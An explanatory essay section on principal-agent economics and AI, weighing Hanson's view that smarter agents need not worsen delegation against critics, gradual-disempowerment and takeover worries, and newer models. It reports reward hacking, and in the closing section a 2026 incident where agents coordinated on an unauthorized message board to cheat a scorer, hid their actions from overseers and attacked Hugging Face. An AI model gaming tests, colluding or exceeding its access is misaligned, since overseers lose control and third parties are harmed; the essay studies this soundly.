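The worry about lost influence returned in 2025, when Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control through "gradual disempowerment", without any sudden takeover. Companies, culture and governments serve people partly because they need people to work and take part, and that need weakens as AI replaces people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) objects that people would still own the capital, and that competition could push AI wages down to subsistence or governments could tax them. On this view, if AI systems are well aligned, it is much more likely that a few people will end up with power than that everyone will lose it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving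 out the opposition that would slow them down.

The objection about capital holds only if owners keep control of what they own. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin that a small group of "legacy humans" might own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's without producing or deciding anything. He compared them to kings who owned everything and still ended up as figureheads. He said they would not necessarily lose their property, since keeping them alive would be very cheap, but he was unsure whether anyone would keep respecting their claim to it.

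## What does economics say about agents smarter than the people they serve?

Hanson's second argument against an agency apocalypse, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, was that economists who study delegation had not found that losses from it grow much faster once the agents are smarter than their employers. Without this argument, someone could accept that losses grow in step with the work but still expect smarter agents to be an exception.

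### What makes delegation hard

Economists have found plenty of other things that make agents harder to manage. On Hanson's list, delegation tends to go worse when:

- the principal and other agents can see less of what the agent knows and does
- information about results is noisier, or results depend more on luck and less on effort
- the principal and the agent are more impatient and more averse to risk
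- the agent is harder to replace
- the principal can threaten more extreme outcomes
- agents can coordinate with one another more easily

A car owner is in a weak position with the only mechanic in town, for example, or with two mechanics who have agreed on their prices. The agent's intelligence is not among the listed causes of such weakness. Hanson added that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational, and in that sense infinitely smart, yet the rents agents earn in these models are typically modest.

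The salesman in the earlier example is an agent of this kind. He works out exactly what each choice is worth to him, and his rent is still only 10. But he has just two choices, to prepare or not to prepare, so a cleverer salesman could not find any others. A commenter on Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* pointed out that if every agent in a model is perfectly rational, the model cannot be used to compare smarter agents with duller ones. Hanson's statement that the literature has not shown smarter agents to be worse would be true even if nobody had studied the question.

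Not all agency theory assumes perfect reasoning. *Agency Theory*, an overview from Newcastle University, describes a version in which both parties have limited foresight. The mathematical version assumes much more of both the principal and the agent. Foss and Stea (2013) give the example of a principal who knows the agent's taste for risk perfectly, and they call such assumptions strong and contentious.

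### The twelve-year-old monarch

Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He did not find it obvious that the child would be worse off on average with a smarter agent, or if all the available agents were smarter. He found it even less obvious that the smartest possible agents would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspected the opposite.

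Christiano answered in the comments that the child could lose because of competition with neighbors. Once a neighboring king has much smarter advisers, the child has to defer more and more to advisers to keep up, as the kingdom becomes too complex for a child to understand. Hanson asked for a model in which two competitors both lose when the agents they can choose from get smarter. Arms races have this structure, since each side gains by arming and both would be better off if neither did, but Christiano did not show that hiring smart advisers has it too.

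Armstrong cited historical cases of agents turning on the rulers they were supposed to serve. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his "protector", Richard III. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at the age of ten, and his main administrator deposed him after 36 days. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest even though he was an adult. Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and that economists mostly study settings where institutions are strong enough to punish them. Hanson's argument therefore requires institutions or rivals that can restrain very powerful AI systems, and Armstrong did not think people could count on having them.

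A commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen these child rulers because their advisers deposed them. To test whether advisers much wiser than their ruler are dangerous, one would have to compare how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adults. If the rates were the same, the gap in wisdom would seem to make no difference. Nobody in the discussion had the rates. The commenter added that this test cannot show what happens when advisers are smarter than any human, because children and adults have much the same kind of advisers. Armstrong replied that he had used child rulers because Hanson did, and that he wanted an example of an agency failure that economists rarely list.

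Hanson made a similar objection to Armstrong's examples. He wrote that history contains many agency failures, including some with smart agents, but that a few cases hardly show agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter.

Another commenter thought the average was the wrong measure, because smarter agents might make the successes better and the failures worse. People would then gain on average while the risk of a catastrophe rises. If 1,000 AI systems each have an independent 0.1% chance of turning on their owners, the chance that at least one does is 63%. How much that matters depends on how much damage one system can do before others stop it, so Armstrong's question about institutions applies here too.

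### The missing models

Christiano also pointed out that the standard models make the principal infinitely smart. He expected a principal who reasons less well than the agent to have much the same problems as one who knows less. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of hidden information cause agency failures, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more information of those kinds. He added that economists did have some models in which the agent is perfectly rational and the principal has bounded rationality, meaning limits on what it can foresee or work out, and that those models did not show huge added rents.

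Models of agents smarter than the people they serve would be the best evidence for Hanson's claim. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of his AI Impacts interview asked which models he meant. Hanson answered with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The commenter, who had already searched Google Scholar and the five review papers cited in Hanson's post, asked again. Hanson suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and linked to three papers. The commenter replied that in all three, either only the agent's rationality was limited or both parties had the same limits.

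One of the three, *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships*, reports a laboratory experiment. The players' behavior never matched standard agency theory, and a model that allows for mistakes fit much better. The result is a reason to distrust models that assume people are perfectly rational, but it does not show how a weak principal would fare against a much smarter agent.

Shah had also looked for such models and found none. He doubted that any would change his mind about an extreme case, a superintelligent AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He agreed that this scenario was not very likely, but used it to show why he could not believe that agency problems stay modest however smart the agent is.

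Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, asked several specialists in contract theory, and found two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists usually have the reverse case in mind, such as a firm (the principal) that profits from its customers' mistakes. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could certainly model a limited principal, but mostly haven't because of the questions they were asking. Hanson's 234,000 papers therefore provide very little evidence about a principal who cannot keep up with the agent. He could still be right that such a principal does fine, but he would need other grounds.

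Politics offers a real example of principals who reason badly. In a review essay quoted in Econlib's *The Red Herring* (2008), the reviewer blames many political agency problems on irrational voters, who give politicians the same pay whether they do well or badly and then complain about the results. But these problems come from the incentives voters set, and the example doesn't show whether cleverer politicians make them worse.

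Carlier and Davidson also found the literature hard to apply to AI because its results depend heavily on the details of each model, as in the salesman example, where a deposit of 10 removed the whole rent. They concluded that there is no general answer to how large the rents of AI systems will be. This counts against confident predictions of either modest or ruinous rents.

Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce any lawful contract. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable for AI systems about as smart as people, or where other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They added, crediting Garfinkel, that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement. That requires people to discover the problem early, but Christiano's influence-seeking systems would keep their agreements until a crisis. Carlier and Davidson suggested that military security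 might offer a closer comparison than economics, since rulers have long had to worry about their own guards.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

In the standard model, a rational principal can always decline to delegate. Shah noted that the model therefore rules out from the start an AI system that leaves people worse off than if they had never used it. The result changes under what economists call unawareness, where the agent can do something the principal has never thought of.

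Suppose the salesman can do one more thing. He can promise the client, in the owner's name, a guarantee that makes the sale certain, costs him nothing and will later cost her 1,000. The owner has never thought of this, so she offers her usual commission of 25. Preparing for the meeting would earn him his usual rent of 10. The guarantee earns him 25. He gives it, and the owner ends up with

100 − 25 − 1,000 = −925.

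He gains only 15 more by ruining her than he would have earned honestly, and he needs no ill will toward her to do it. His motive is the commission, which was meant to make him work hard.

Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, made the same point about an AI system rewarded for cutting carbon dioxide. Its owner expects it to capture carbon and overlooks a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett said that such a model is easy to write down, and that this may be why economists have given it little attention. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such outcomes cannot happen.

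Hanson was not persuaded, according to his Alignment Forum comments in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*. He argued that real agency relations no doubt contain plenty of unawareness, and that economists would have good reason to add it to their models if models without it failed to explain a large part of real agency problems. He said critics should either argue that unawareness about AI is very different in kind or scale, or build the models and show that they add something. Carlier answered that the economists he had asked thought little could be learned from such models, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still a useful model.

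He was right that a simple model can be useful. Suppose the owner thinks there is a probability q that she has overlooked some ruinous action. Offering the commission then brings her 60(1 − q) − 925q on average. Paying nothing brings her 40, provided that a salesman without a commission has no reason to offer the guarantee. She should offer the commission only if q is below about 2%.

But agency models cannot give the value of q for a real AI system. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has said that simple terms in a system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions, which implies that q is tiny. Carlier and Davidson expected a more intelligent agent to think of more actions, including some that its principal had not anticipated. If they are right, intelligence makes delegation more dangerous in a way that the salesman's original two choices cannot show. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete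 Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from a neighboring part of economics, the study of contracts that do not cover every situation.

### Newer evidence about AI agents

The most direct evidence against Hanson comes from machine learning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a preprint by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, quotes a 2022 conference paper which found that more capable agents often exploit mistakes in the reward they are given, scoring higher than less capable agents on the reward as written but lower on what the designers wanted. This is close to the comparison Hanson asked for, in which the principal's mistake stays the same and the agent gets better. The finding does not hold in every case and concerns rewards that were wrong to begin with, but Christiano's worry about proxies was also about rewards that are slightly wrong.

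A small early test of language models gave less clear results. In 2023 Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson described their experiments in a comment under Hanson's post, agreeing with him that people should look at how real systems behave. They gave models a simple online shopping task in which the model's aims conflicted with the customer's. Both GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4 overrode what the customer wanted. When the customer knew less, GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior more than GPT-4, which kept more rigidly to the behavior it had learned in training.

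Both results raise the question of whether contract theory fits AI systems, since the theory assumes that agents change their behavior when their pay changes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats whether AI systems do this as something to measure, arguing that a contract gives an incentive only if the agent's behavior can respond to it.

Newer contract models mostly still omit the case of an agent smarter than its principal. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken, the reverse of the worry about AI. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent is the company that sells an AI service, and the customer cannot see which model it uses. An affordable inspection that reveals the model removes the problem. It can also benefit the seller, because it may make an expensive model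 worth buying when it otherwise would not be.

Some of this work supports Hanson's emphasis on hidden information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that in economic theory, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. In theory, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve her, while an agent who shares her aims can still do the wrong thing if the two have different information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI researchers have coined new terms for kinds of secret disobedience that economists had already defined.

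If hidden information is the main problem, a lot depends on how well people can check the agent's work. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, the paper "Some Simple Economics of AGI" concludes that people's ability to control and benefit from an economy run mostly by machines will depend on how they use their capacity to monitor and verify. The published version of Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on agency law as well as economics. In both fields, the principal is vulnerable because controlling the agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one.

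Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modeled a whole economy in which firms delegate work to AI agents. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, A. The agent diverts an amount b to something its owner never authorized, such as passing a test without doing the real work. It chooses b to maximize

m·Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, m is the fraction of profit that the owners can expect to keep, and f is the agent's score on the unauthorized task. The agent goes on diverting capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score.

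Markets limit this diversion to some extent. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms at once. That lowers m, which makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion. The same economy can settle at a low level of diversion or at a high one that leaves people poorer. Pinter asked leading AI models to guess at plausible numbers, and their central estimates gave only one outcome, with relatively little diversion.

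In Pinter's model, losses from delegation can grow disproportionately because owners cannot enforce how their agents use the capacity. The agents' intelligence is not the cause, since the owners know what their agents want and foresee what they will do.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a rough check of Hanson's list against real AI agents. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack.

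Three of Hanson's factors were clearly present. The agents' actions were hidden, since OpenAI did not know they were hacking Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Information about results was poor, because an agent could hope to pass the test without doing the task. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

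The agents also coordinated easily. Axios reports that one agent assigned jobs to the others. Some agents gave up their own attempts at the test to gather information for the rest. Economists often rely on competition between agents to keep them honest, but these agents shared what they found instead of competing.

On the other hand, agents who are easy to replace should be easier to manage, according to Hanson's list. These agents were close to interchangeable, because one unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the activity. But replacing an agent does little good if the replacement joins the same group.

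Nobody gave the same test to a less capable group of agents under the same conditions, so the incident cannot show how much intelligence mattered by itself. It does show a problem with Hanson's phrase "all else equal", because the other items on his list get worse as agents get better at organizing, hiding their actions and finding weaknesses in a scoring system, all of which take some ability. Smarter agents could therefore be harder to manage in practice even if intelligence adds no difficulty when everything else is held fixed.

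The losses were far from apocalyptic, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had delegated nothing to these agents. Pinter cites the attack as an example of one firm's AI agents harming other firms, a possibility that the usual principal-agent account leaves out.

In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson called it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor their powerful AI systems would fail to notice radical changes in the systems' goals. The investigators did not report such a change. But hundreds of these agents took part in an attack that lasted several days while OpenAI was testing them, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing.
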